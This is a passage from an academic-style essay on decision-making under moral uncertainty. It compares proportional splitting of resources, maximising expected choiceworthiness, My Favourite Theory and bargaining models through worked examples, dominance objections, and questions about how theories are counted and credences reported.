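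The analogy with bargaining also doesn't explain why the owners would respect each other's shares. When real people disagree, the stronger side sometimes takes everything. The Happier Lives Institute paper calls this "overpowering" and notes that between two theories it would give the same result as My Favourite Theory. The paper suggests that the stronger side would usually hold back because it will need the weaker side's cooperation later. That reason doesn't apply to a single permanent decision, so in that case the model has to assume that the owners' rights are secure.

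One argument for the second step doesn't rely on either analogy. Suppose that each theory is owed a share that depends only on its own credence, that a theory with no credence gets nothing, and that the shares always add up to the whole. Then merging two theories with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 into one with a credence of 0.5 can't change what the remaining theories get, so the merged theory must receive the sum of the two original shares. Only the proportional rule does this for every combination of credences without giving any theory a negative share. So someone who accepts that theories are owed shares of this kind has good reason to make the shares match the credences.

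But it is hard to see why she should accept that. If a moral theory can be owed anything, the true theory is presumably owed everything and the false ones nothing. A credence of 0.6 in theory A would then be a credence of 0.6 that A is owed all 100 units. That is very different from being confident that A is owed 60 of them, and it leaves open what to do about the 40% chance that A is owed nothing.

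A defender could say that the owners are only a device for finding a good compromise. We should then judge the device by its recommendations, which is how Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proposed to choose a disagreement point. The proportional point does well by that test if we already think Jane should split her fortune in proportion to her credences. Someone who doesn't think so can choose another disagreement point or reject bargaining. The resistance to fanaticism and the limits on demandingness then matter more than the talk of ownership, because people can value them without sharing the intuition about Jane.

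### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices involve no resources to divide. In Trolley, an agent could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people. She has a credence of 0.1 that she should push him and 0.9 that doing so would violate his rights. A halfway option wouldn't help, because even if she could dangle his legs over the track so that he survived and one of the two people was saved, she would still violate his rights.

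Lloyd extends his theory to such choices with a lottery. Each owner gets a ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in her theory, and the winner decides what the agent does. Before the draw, the owners can trade tickets or promise to act in a certain way if they win. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, similarly imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, and then each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a majority doesn't get its way every time.

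The owners can sometimes agree on an option before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. The agent can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it, or block neither and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. She gives equal credence to two theories. On the first, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on the second it counts a quarter as much. An even lottery over which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, calculated from the number of animals saved (the paper gives 16 and 8, which leads to the same result). Both owners prefer blocking neither to the lottery, so they agree to it.

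In Trolley, the owners have nothing to agree on, so the agent should push the man with a probability of 0.1. Many people will find this appalling. If the draw selects pushing, she kills someone while 90% sure that it is gravely wrong, and she has learned nothing about ethics from the draw. One author finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

They therefore offer a version without randomness. The owners bargain as if the lottery were real, and the agent then chooses whichever option would have been most likely to win. In Trolley, she doesn't push. The parliamentary model discussed in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* already had a "fake randomization step". Kaczmarek and colleagues deny that the change is ad hoc, since a theory of this kind is meant to recommend a definite action.

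But it removes much of what made the theory distinctive. When the owners reach no deal, the agent chooses the option with the most credence, as under My Favourite Option. When they do reach a deal, the owner with more credence may have made concessions to avoid a lottery that was never going to take place.

The difference also matters for resources that come in pieces. Suppose that the agent in the 60/40 case has 100 indivisible units and decides about them one at a time, with no deals between the owners. If she holds a separate lottery for each unit, as Lloyd proposes, A's use will get between 50 and 70 of them about 97% of the time. With more and smaller units, the result gets closer to a 60/40 split. If she removes the randomness from each decision, A's use gets every unit, even though she would split the same fund 60/40 if it were divisible.

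The results of bargaining can also depend on which choices the agent considers together. This is the other main reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt lean towards MEC. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but spending the money on extinction risk matters far more. On common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. If she considers the choices separately, bargaining recommends tossing a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories, using Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. If she considers them together, it recommends letting the two die and spending the money on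 extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about both matters at once, so she should. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the theory doesn't require anyone to consider every future choice. This seems a reasonable answer for Jenny, but it means the theory could require two people with the same credences, facing the same series of choices, to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

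## Is proportional splitting incoherent?

Whichever rule an agent uses, it will usually pick an allocation that some theory ranks below another available one, so that alone is no objection to splitting. The dominance objection is much more serious. It applies if a rule picks an allocation that every theory she finds credible ranks below the same alternative. She then knows that she could have done better, even though she doesn't know which theory is true.

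The objection doesn't require comparing stakes across theories, because each theory ranks the two allocations on its own scale. Someone who favours proportional splitting because such comparisons are impossible therefore has to take the objection seriously. Gustafsson's objection to MFT has the same form, but it relies on credences that change over time, whereas credences stay fixed here.

The problem does not arise in the 60/40 case. The two theories' totals always add up to 600, so any gain on A is an equal loss on B, and no division of the units is better than another on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that whenever two theories disagree about two options, every mixture of the options is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other mixture is better on one theory without being worse on the other. Splitting still lowers expected choiceworthiness by 32 units, but that figure depends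 on weighing the theories against each other.

The split avoids the dominance objection only if there is no good third use. Suppose there is one, worth 3.5 per unit on both theories. Moving 40 units out of each original use leaves 20 in A's use and puts 80 in the third. This allocation is worth 380 on A and 300 on B, compared with 340 and 260 for the 60/40 split. Taking one unit from each original use loses 6 on each theory, so moving both units to the third use is better on both theories if it is worth more than 3 per unit. The objection therefore succeeds here if the third use is even slightly more than 60% as good as the best use on each theory.

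### Splits that are worse on both theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more extreme example, called Procreation. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people improves the world, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong because it harms them terribly. She can use her savings to fund a fertility initiative, which leads to two more births, or a contraception initiative, which leads to two fewer. She can also give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which both theories consider worthwhile but not the best use of her money. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she gives to fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are:

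- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If she splits her savings between the first two initiatives, they cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both theories, the same as doing nothing. Giving everything to malaria prevention is worth 3 on both.

The problem remains when credences are unequal. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the proportional split is worth 8 on total utilitarianism and −8 on anti-natalism. If Jane moves a tenth of her savings from each initiative to bed nets, those values rise to 8.6 and −7.4. Whenever she funds both initiatives, she can do better on both theories by moving equal amounts from each to bed nets.

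We can imagine that each theory has an owner who controls its share, as in the bargaining models. For the utilitarian owner, giving to the fertility initiative does more good than giving to bed nets, whatever the other owner does. For the anti-natalist owner, the same is true of giving to contraception. Each owner makes the best use of her own share, but together they waste both shares. Derek Parfit called such a situation an "Each-We Dilemma". The waste can be much greater than in Procreation. In a similar case of Lloyd's, splitting 100 units is worth 0 on each theory, while a compromise is worth 900 on each, out of a possible 1,000.

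Splitting can also fail when the theories' aims don't conflict. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Mining Safari case, a mine is flooding, with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other, and the agent has a pile of bricks. If she treats the bricks as her endowment and uses half at each shaft, the water washes bricks and debris into both shafts and kills all the animals. Blocking either shaft completely, or blocking neither, is better on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think only an excessively literal reading of the proportional rule recommends splitting the bricks. But many ordinary projects achieve little on half a budget. If A's owner and B's owner each want to build a hospital that costs 80 units, a 60/40 split funds neither, though both might prefer either hospital to none.

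Lloyd's case Priorities is more worrying, because neither split in it seems wrong. An agent has equal credence in theories T1 and T2. She gets 100 units now, which she must spend on D or E, and another 100 later, which she must spend on E or F. The value of her spending is 10*d* + 2*e* + *f* on T1 and *d* + 2*e* + 10*f* on T2, where *d*, *e* and *f* are the total amounts spent on each. If she splits each endowment evenly between the theories, T1's half goes to D and then to E, and T2's half goes to E and then to F.

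| Plan | D | E | F | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split each endowment | 50 | 100 | 50 | 750 | 750 |
| Spend the first on D and the second on F | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Each split is efficient on its own. Spending the whole first endowment on D would gain 400 on T1 but lose 50 on T2, and spending the whole second endowment on F would gain 400 on T2 but lose 50 on T1. Together, however, the two splits do 350 worse on both theories than making both of these changes. So an agent can apply the proportional rule correctly to each choice and still end up with a plan she should reject whichever theory is true.

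### Fixed budgets and exchange rates

Nuno Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, raises a similar objection to a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year. He infers the funder's values from the grants it makes and the ones it turns down.

Suppose that one cause produces "greens", the other produces "reds", and all grants are the same size. In the first year, the funder prefers a grant worth 10 greens to one worth 2 reds, so it must value a green at more than 0.2 reds. It also prefers a grant worth 3 reds to one worth 5 greens, so it must value a green at less than 0.6 reds. The next year, there are fewer good opportunities in the green cause and more in the red one, but the budgets stay the same. If the funder now makes a grant worth 4 greens and turns down one worth 6 reds, it is acting as if a green were worth more than 1.5 reds.

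This left the funder with fewer greens and fewer reds than it could have had for the same money. Moving the price of one grant from red to green in the first year would have gained it 5 greens and lost it 3 reds. Moving the same amount from green to red in the second year would have lost it 4 greens and gained it 6 reds. Overall, it would have had one more green and three more reds without spending more in either year.

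Sempere thinks the objection also applies to a proposal to follow each theory in a random fraction of cases equal to one's credence in it. Someone with credences of 0.2 in Kantianism, 0.3 in virtue ethics and 0.5 in utilitarianism would follow Kantianism in a random fifth of her choices, whether or not those choices mattered most by Kantian standards.

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo replied that the problem comes from the fixed annual budgets, not from having several worldviews. A funder with only one worldview would also waste money if it had to spend the same amount every year. The solution is to let each worldview borrow from its own future budget or save for later. In the example above, if the green cause moves the price of one grant from the second year to the first, it gains 5 greens and loses 4. If the red cause saves the same amount in the first year, it gains 6 reds and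 loses 3. The result is the same as before, and neither cause has subsidised the other. Borrowing isn't always enough, though. In Priorities the agent can't save anything, so T1 can spend more on D in the first period only if T2 gives up some of its share.

Ngo also supports trade between worldviews, but he warns that it could undermine the purpose of separate budgets, which is to protect each worldview in case another is badly wrong. For example, if risks from AI looked more alarming every year, a budget focused on them might keep borrowing from one focused on factory farming, on the promise that the money would be repaid when the risks looked less alarming.

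Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, pointed out that charities need stable funding. It would be hard to build any animal welfare organisations if their funding swung from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years. Sempere suggested rebalancing the budgets every few years instead. He also admitted that nobody can yet estimate the value of most grants well enough to find the improvements reliably. Some apparent Pareto improvements will therefore not be improvements once the costs of finding and making them are included, but this seems unlikely to be true of all of them.

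The objection is also stronger against budgets for causes than against budgets for moral theories. Sempere imagined a world with only one animal left, a koala, and a funder that spent its entire animal budget on it. Michael St Jules replied that on most theories where animals matter, humans matter at least as much, so someone following such a theory would spend the money on people.

### What happens when the theories trade

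Letting the imaginary owners trade is the obvious answer to the dominance objection. In Procreation, the disagreement point is worth 0 to each owner, so the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two values:

(10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*)(−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*) = 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)²

The product is largest when *m* = 1, so Jane gives everything to malaria prevention. In Priorities, T2's owner agrees to buy D in the first period if T1's owner buys F in the second. Lloyd's theory and that of Kaczmarek and colleagues allow only deals that can't be Pareto improved, so the objection fails against an agent whose deal covers all her choices.

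But this reply concedes a good deal to MEC. Suppose we plot each possible allocation on a graph, with its value on theory A along one axis and its value on theory B along the other. Suppose also that the set of points is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the set never leaves it. The set is convex if the agent can divide her resources as she likes and returns never increase with scale. If an allocation is efficient, no other point is higher on one theory without being lower on the other. We can then draw a straight line through the efficient point with the whole set on one side of it. The slope of that line gives us two weights, neither of them negative, for which the allocation maximises

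*w*_A × V_A + *w*_B × V_B

An agent whose theories trade until no Pareto improvement is left therefore chooses as if she were maximising a weighted sum of their values. An agent who follows MEC also maximises such a sum, with each weight equal to her credence in the theory multiplied by an exchange rate between the theories' units.

In *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019) trace the general result to the economists Takashi Negishi and Hal Varian. They also prove an exact version for parties with linear values dividing a set of objects, in which an allocation is efficient if and only if there are positive weights for which each object goes only to parties whose weighted value for it is highest.

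In the 60/40 case, the proportional split maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are equal. Under MEC, they are equal only when the exchange rate is 1.5 units on A to one on B, and at that rate every division scores the same. So trading leads to the same choice as MEC with that exchange rate and a rule for breaking ties.

The result has more dramatic consequences when an agent has several kinds of resource. In an example of Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's, two people divide a farm, a house and a car. Suppose instead that the owners of theories A and B are dividing them, and that each values only what she controls:

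| Resource | Value to A's owner | Value to B's owner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 4 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| House | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Car | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the agent has credence 0.6 in A and splits each item 60/40, A's owner gets 4.5 and B's owner gets 3.3. If A's owner instead takes the farm and the house and B's owner takes the car, they get 6.5 and 5 respectively. The Nash bargaining solution selects this second deal when the proportional split is the disagreement point, so the agent doesn't divide any of the items.

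To see why, suppose that both owners have part of the house and part of the car. A's owner would give up some of the car for more of the house, and B's owner would gladly accept. They can make such a trade whenever they share two items with different ratios of value, so they will keep trading until they share at most one. Two theories with linear values will therefore share at most one kind of resource, apart from ties in relative value. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show that five parties never need to share more than four kinds.

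In Lloyd's example, Kathleen is torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations, and she has to decide how to use her working life and her money. Suppose the most useful thing she can do is donate to health charities on the first theory, and do climate research on the second. The owners would then trade hours for money. Kathleen might split her working hours between climate research and software development, and give all her spare money to health charities.

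A single fund of money is one kind of resource, and all its units have the same ratio of value, so the owners in the 60/40 case can share it in any proportion. But money in different years can count as different kinds of resource, as in Priorities, where each endowment goes entirely to one theory's favoured use after the trade. Diminishing returns can justify dividing several kinds at once, because the ratio of value changes as an owner gets more of a resource. Without diminishing returns, an agent whose theories trade will mostly specialise.

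### What is left of the proportional share?

Proportional shares still have two roles in a trading model, and one is to set the weights. The weighted-sum result shows that an efficient agent acts as if she had weights, but not what those weights should be. MEC can set them only with an exchange rate between theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. If the owners start with proportional shares and trade, they reach an allocation without needing an exchange rate.

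The proportional split also guarantees each theory a minimum, since no owner will accept a deal that leaves her worse off than the split would. Maximising a weighted sum gives no such guarantee, however plausible the weights.

Sempere complains that weights arrived at by trade are "dangling", since they depend on things like who is in a better negotiating position. Imaginary owners don't differ in their skill at negotiating, but a similar complaint still applies. Suppose a new charity nearly doubles what a unit can achieve in B's favoured use, from 5 to 9 on theory B. The proportional split stays at 60/40 and is still efficient. B's scale hasn't changed either, but the split now maximises a weighted sum only if a unit of value on B gets half as much weight as a unit on A. An agent who splits 60/40 both before and after the charity appears has therefore changed theory B's weight because of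 a fact about charities.

Ngo defends dangling values by arguing that multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten doesn't change its recommendations, so there are no natural weights to find. St Jules adds that asking the funder to estimate the relative values assumes away most of the problem of moral uncertainty. Sempere thinks a single funder could estimate these values by introspection, much as people estimate probabilities.

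Ngo and St Jules seem right that nobody has found the correct weights. But even if there are no natural weights, that doesn't mean they should change whenever new opportunities appear. The agent could avoid the losses Sempere describes by picking weights once and keeping them. Sempere himself mentions that the parts of an agent could negotiate an exchange rate at the start and act as one from then on.

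### Which choices belong together?

Trading prevents losses only among the choices that the owners consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their case of Jenny, who has one decision to make about killing and another about charity, the values on utilitarianism and common-sense morality, in that order, are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
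| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

When Jenny considers the two choices separately, bargaining recommends tossing a coin for each. If she does, there is a one in four chance that she will kill the one person and support homeless people. This is 18 units worse on both theories than letting two die and funding work on extinction risk. The version of the Moral Marketplace Theory that removes randomness permits any option tied for the highest probability, so Jenny may choose the worse combination deliberately.

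MEC doesn't have this problem as long as both theories treat the two decisions as independent. Letting two die instead of killing one gains 19 on common-sense morality and loses 1 on utilitarianism. Funding extinction risk reduction instead of homelessness relief gains 19 on utilitarianism and loses 1 on common-sense morality. With equal credences and the units in the table, Jenny should let the two die and fund extinction risk reduction under MEC, whether she makes the decisions together or years apart.

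Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now, a view called "decisionism". This gives a sensible meaning to the word "available" in the dominance objection. Nobody can blame an agent for missing a better plan that she could never have adopted. But she may still end up worse off because of what she can't foresee. If the agent in Priorities doesn't know that a second endowment is coming, she will split the first between D and E and lose the chance of the better outcome. An agent with fixed, equal weights would buy D, because a unit of it is worth 11 in total and a unit of E is worth 4. She would later buy F for the same reason, and get 1,100 on each theory without any foresight.

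Lloyd tries to cover more of the future by letting the owners make conditional contracts. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and 100 units to spend on G or H. She has a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later, to spend on I or J. The value of her spending is 2*g* + *h* + *i* − 16*j* on T1 and *g* + 2*h* − 6*i* + *j* on T2. With no deal, the expected values are 0 on T1 and 100 on T2. Because spending on J is so bad on T1, T1's owner agrees to spend her first 50 units on H if T2's owner promises to spend about 25 units of any second endowment on I. The deal works as insurance for T1's owner and raises the expected values to about 36 on T1 and 115 on T2.

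Lloyd thinks that if the second endowment does arrive, the agent should follow the deal the owners would have made if they had known it was coming, because the "dead hand" of past evidence shouldn't govern her. That deal gives I only 55 units, down from 75 under the original contract. But if the agent follows this policy, the expected value on T1 at the start is about −33, compared with 0 without any deal, so the revision breaks the guaranteed minimum. Keeping the original contract would preserve the minimum, but the agent would then have to ignore what she has learned.

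A theorem in social choice suggests that this kind of difficulty is hard to avoid. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) shows that if a rule for choosing among the combinations of welfare a group could achieve is both Pareto-optimal and linear, it must maximise a weighted sum of the members' welfare. Linearity means, roughly, that if chance will determine which of two problems the group faces, the rule gives the same results whether the group decides before or after it finds out. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) confirms that, for two parties, other considerations can affect such a rule's choices only by breaking ties.

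If theories take the place of people, an agent has to fix her weights in advance if she wants her choices to be efficient however she groups or times them. She could still use proportional shares to choose the weights, but she would have to give up the guaranteed minimum in individual choices. In the 60/40 case, she would give all 100 units to one use unless her weights were exactly equal.

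## Do the shares depend on how the theories are counted?

An agent who gives each theory a share or a weight needs a list of theories, and can write that list in more than one way. Utilitarianism might be one entry or several, since utilitarians disagree about what well-being is and whose well-being counts. If a rule gives different answers when the same beliefs are grouped differently, its recommendations are partly arbitrary.

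MFT has this fault. Suppose the agent in the 60/40 case notices that theory A comes in two slightly different versions, and she has a credence of 0.3 in each. Both versions favour A's use for all 100 units, but her favourite theory is now B, at 0.4, so MFT moves everything to B's use. MacAskill and Ord make the same point with a choice about whether to kill one person to save ten. Under MFT, someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory should kill the one. But she should not kill if she learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her 0.6 equally between them.

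Lloyd gives a more extreme example. An agent has credence 0.01 in each of 98 theories, all of which rank one act as the best available and another as the worst. She has credence 0.02 in one further theory, which reverses that ranking. Under MFT, she should follow the single theory, which means doing what she is 98% sure is the worst thing she could do.

### When are two views one theory?

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a criterion to go with MFT. Two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If she is certain of this for the two forms of utilitarianism, they count as one theory with a credence of 0.6, and the distinction between them no longer changes what she should do.

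MacAskill and Ord reply that real differences between versions are common, so the criterion would leave most people with a tiny credence in their favourite theory. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller total distributed equally. She has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. She has credence 0.98 in prioritarianism, but she isn't sure how much extra weight the worse off should get, so she has credence 0.01 in each of 98 versions. All 98 favour the equal distribution, though they would disagree in some very rare cases. Under the criterion, they are therefore 98 different theories, and Tracy should follow utilitarianism.

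Gustafsson thinks this objection must rely on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. This is My Favourite Option, which leads to money pumps. A weaker principle, that a theory with minuscule credence should never settle a choice, would lead to the same kind of cycle, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them. The second is the intuition that the 98 versions belong together. In that case, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and MFT can adopt it.

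MacAskill and colleagues deny assuming that people should never do what is almost certainly wrong, since MEC itself can require such acts when the stakes are high enough. Gustafsson's point about grouping is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't supply the principle MFT needs. It implies only that some such principle exists if the intuition about Tracy is sound.

Gustafsson also suggests that a bias against prioritarianism may be deserved, because the exact weight it gives the worse off is arbitrary and arbitrariness is a drawback in a moral theory. This seems to count the same fault twice. If arbitrariness makes prioritarianism less plausible, Tracy should already have lowered her credence in it, and she is still 98% sure that some version is true.

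The criterion's wording seems to have another odd consequence. If Tracy knew that this was the last moral choice of her life, she could be certain that the 98 versions would never disagree again. They would then count as one theory with a credence of 0.98, and she should choose the equal distribution. If she had more choices ahead, she should choose the unequal one, even though her moral beliefs would be the same.

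MacAskill and colleagues also discuss a coarser version of MFT, which Gustafsson developed from a suggestion of Tarsney's. The agent groups together theories whose stakes she can compare, finds the group with the highest total credence, and maximises expected choiceworthiness within it. This gives the intuitive answer for Tracy if the prioritarian theories are comparable with one another. If no two theories are comparable, each forms its own group and utilitarianism wins again with a credence of 0.02. If all of them are comparable, there is only one group and the rule is the same as MEC. So the agent has to decide which theories are comparable before she can apply this version, and much of MFT's appeal was that she didn't have to.

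### Adding up the credences

Proportional splitting is much less sensitive to how the theories are counted. As Kaczmarek and colleagues formulate it, each charity's share is proportional to the agent's credence in the theories that recommend it. If A is divided into two versions with credence 0.3 each, A's use still gets 60 units, the same as with one version at 0.6. If Tracy were dividing a budget, 98 units in every hundred would go to the more equal programme, which the 98 prioritarian theories recommend. MEC has the same advantage, because 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 equals 0.6 × 5.

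Neither rule requires the agent to decide how many theories there are, which also makes both rules easier for ordinary people to use. MacAskill and Ord credit an anonymous reviewer with observing that real decision-makers have credences in partial theories, or in single claims such as "eating meat is wrong", and seldom in complete moral theories. Someone might be 40% confident that climate charities are the best use of her money, and she can give them 40% of that money without knowing which complete theory her belief belongs to.

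The protection is complete only when the variants agree about what to fund. Suppose B is a family of 40 theories, each with a credence of 0.01 and each favouring a different project. The family still gets 40 units, but as 40 grants of one unit each, which may be too little for any of the projects to achieve anything. The imaginary owners of these theories could agree to pool their money, but the result would then depend on how they bargain.

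### Equal shares, bundles and bargaining

A funder who distrusts its own credences might give every worldview on its list the same amount. With A and B on the list, each gets 50 units. If A is listed as two worldviews, those two together get 67. The retirement savers made the same mistake when they let their investments depend on how many bond funds their provider happened to offer. The funder doesn't have to state any credences, but whoever writes the list in effect chooses them.

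How theories are counted can matter even when each worldview gets a share proportional to its credence, because a worldview may combine views that have little in common. Suppose a funder has credence 0.35 in a view that favours global health, 0.25 in one that favours animal welfare, and 0.40 in one that favours the long-term future. It divides 100 units among worldviews by credence, then spends each worldview's budget on the cause favoured by the most probable view within it.

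| Grouping | Health | Animals | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate worldviews | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Health and animals together | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Health and long-term future together | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Animals and long-term future together | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The funder's beliefs are the same in every row. The shares differ because the funder follows the proportional rule between worldviews but MFT within them. If it also split each worldview's budget by credence, every row would match the first.

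Bargaining raises the problem again if each party has equal weight. Suppose that two parties are dividing 100 units, that each cares only about how many units go to her favoured use, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. The ordinary, or symmetric, Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains. If *x* units go to the first party's use, the product is

*x*(100 − *x*)

This is largest at *x* = 50. Now add an exact duplicate of the second party, who favours the same use. The product becomes

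*x*(100 − *x*)²

This is largest when *x* is about 33, so the duplicated side gets about 67. With nine identical parties on that side, it would get 90.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by using credences as exponents. Multiplying a gain raised to the power 0.25 by itself gives the gain raised to the power 0.5. Two duplicates with credence 0.25 each therefore have the same influence as one theory with credence 0.5, and each side gets 50 units again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and regard its absence as one of MFT's key problems. They cite Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) as one of the existing justifications for weighted bargaining.

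The symmetric rule becomes the weighted rule when every party represents the same amount of credence. In the 60/40 case, we could imagine three identical parties for A and two for B, each representing a credence of 0.2. The symmetric rule then maximises *x*³(100 − *x*)², which gives A's use 60 units.

The Moral Marketplace Theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues seems only partly protected from changes in how the theories are counted. Its starting shares depend on credence, so replacing B's owner with two owners of 20 units each leaves the proportional split unchanged. But it then chooses the deal with the largest unweighted product of the owners' gains, which counts each owner once. One version of the 60/40 case has a third use worth 3.5 per unit on both theories. With one owner per theory, the chosen deal puts about 15 units in A's use and 85 in the third, and the gains over the proportional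 split are 32 on A and 53 on B. With two owners for B, it puts about 8 units in A's use and 92 in the third, and the gains are 21 and 71.

So if the theory uses the plain product, how the agent counts her theories affects who gains most from trade, though no owner can end up worse off than under the original split. Weighting the gains by credence would remove the effect. Lloyd's own bargaining rule, in which the owners gradually lower their demands, also seems to avoid it, since a duplicate would accept the same deals as the original.

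### Regrouping, credences and stakes

The way to get more resources for B's use depends on the rule. The table shows how many of the 100 units go to each use after three changes to the 60/40 case.

| Rule | Original case | Split A into two theories at 0.3 | Move 0.01 of credence from A to B | Multiply B's stakes by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MEC | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
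| Proportional splitting | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 59 / 41 | 60 / 40 |
| Equal shares per theory | 50 / 50 | 67 / 33 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Under MFT, B's advocate should argue that her opponents hold two different views, though under equal shares this would reduce B's share. Under proportional splitting, she should argue that B is more probable. Under MEC, she can argue for a higher credence or for higher stakes, but she can exaggerate the stakes much more, because a credence can't rise above 1.

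Lloyd considers the possible objection that his theory ignores the size of the stakes. He calls the copy of theory B with stakes 100 times as large, which would take all 100 units under MEC, a hundredfold amplification. If the agent moves her credence from B to this copy, nothing changes under Lloyd's theory, because the copy's owner has the same preferences and the same share as B's owner had. If the amplification is real, ignoring it looks like a serious omission.

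Lloyd prefers to reply that stakes cannot be compared between theories, so there is no hundredfold difference to ignore. He mentions that one could instead try to make his theory sensitive to such comparisons, but leaves that to future research.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a theory and its amplification, which ranks all options identically but raises the stakes, can be different views. They imagine someone who thinks the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, and who then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that personal relationships never add moral value. Her family would then matter less than she had thought, and disappointment would be fitting. Or she might conclude that she should regard everyone as family. Strangers would then matter more than she had thought, and a new sense of connection would be fitting.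 The second conclusion is an amplification of the first.

This is a good reason to think that the two views differ, but it may not show by how much. We measure the difference by comparing each view with the one she used to hold, and someone who had never favoured her family would have no such benchmark.

If amplified theories exist, MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading credence over versions of a theory with different stakes. They would give far more credence to a version of prioritarianism that values a typical rich person's year of healthy life about as much as utilitarianism does than to a version that values it a million times as much. But under MEC, a small credence in an amplified version can be as decisive as the long shot C was. Suppose 0.003 of the agent's 0.4 credence in B is in a hundredfold amplification. B's total weight is then 0.397 + (0.003 × 100) = 0.697, more than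 A's 0.6, so all 100 units go to B's use.

MacAskill and colleagues think results like these are no reason to reject comparisons. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected utility. This was no reason to deny that destroying the planet would be far worse than anything else at stake. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a moral theory with more at stake should likewise have more influence.

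The analogy supports taking high stakes seriously when they are real. But physicists could check Teller's hypothesis. No comparable calculation would show whether a moral theory's stakes are 100 times too high, so an agent who follows MEC has little protection against someone who exaggerates those stakes.

### Who sets the credences?

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a rule for moral uncertainty should use the credences an agent actually has or the ones her evidence supports. The choice matters more when credences determine who gets money. If actual credences count, someone who persuades herself to lower her credence in a demanding theory from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the share of her money that proportional splitting assigns to it. She would gain nothing from the same self-deception under MFT, which already ignores that theory. If the rule uses the credences her evidence supports, she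 can't reduce her obligations by wishful thinking, but someone still has to judge what the evidence supports.

Lloyd assumes idealised reasoners with definite credences, but an institution has to get its credences from people, who may have reasons to misstate them. The incentives described here are inferred from how the rules work, not observed in real funders.

Suppose 11 trustees split 100 units between A's use and B's, and A's share is the average of their stated credences in A. Ten of them state credences that average 0.5. The eleventh has a credence of 0.6 and wants A's use to get 60 units. If she is honest, A's use gets about 51. If she claims to be certain of A, it gets about 55, so she does better by exaggerating. Trustees who think A's share is too high have the same reason to claim certainty in B. If enough of them do this, the stated credences will reveal little about what anyone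 believes.

Using the median instead would help. If the eleventh trustee's honest answer is already above the median, raising it to 1 doesn't change the median. But the median works well only for two theories. If three trustees are each certain of a different theory, the median credence in every theory is zero.

Rewarding accuracy can also encourage honesty. An employer can pay a weather forecaster according to how well her stated probabilities match the weather. Moral credences can't be rewarded this way, because nobody will observe which theory was true. The trustees can only question one another's arguments and notice when someone's credences always favour the same cause.

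Proportional splitting limits the damage from each misstated credence, but advocates can always gain by overstating the credence in their theory. Raising the credence in B by 0.05 moves 5 units to B's use, whether the credence started at 0.1 or 0.8. Under MFT or MEC, the same change usually moves nothing, but in the running example it would move all 100 units if the credence in B rose from 0.48 to 0.53.

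## Is dividing resources among people the same as hedging one agent's doubts?

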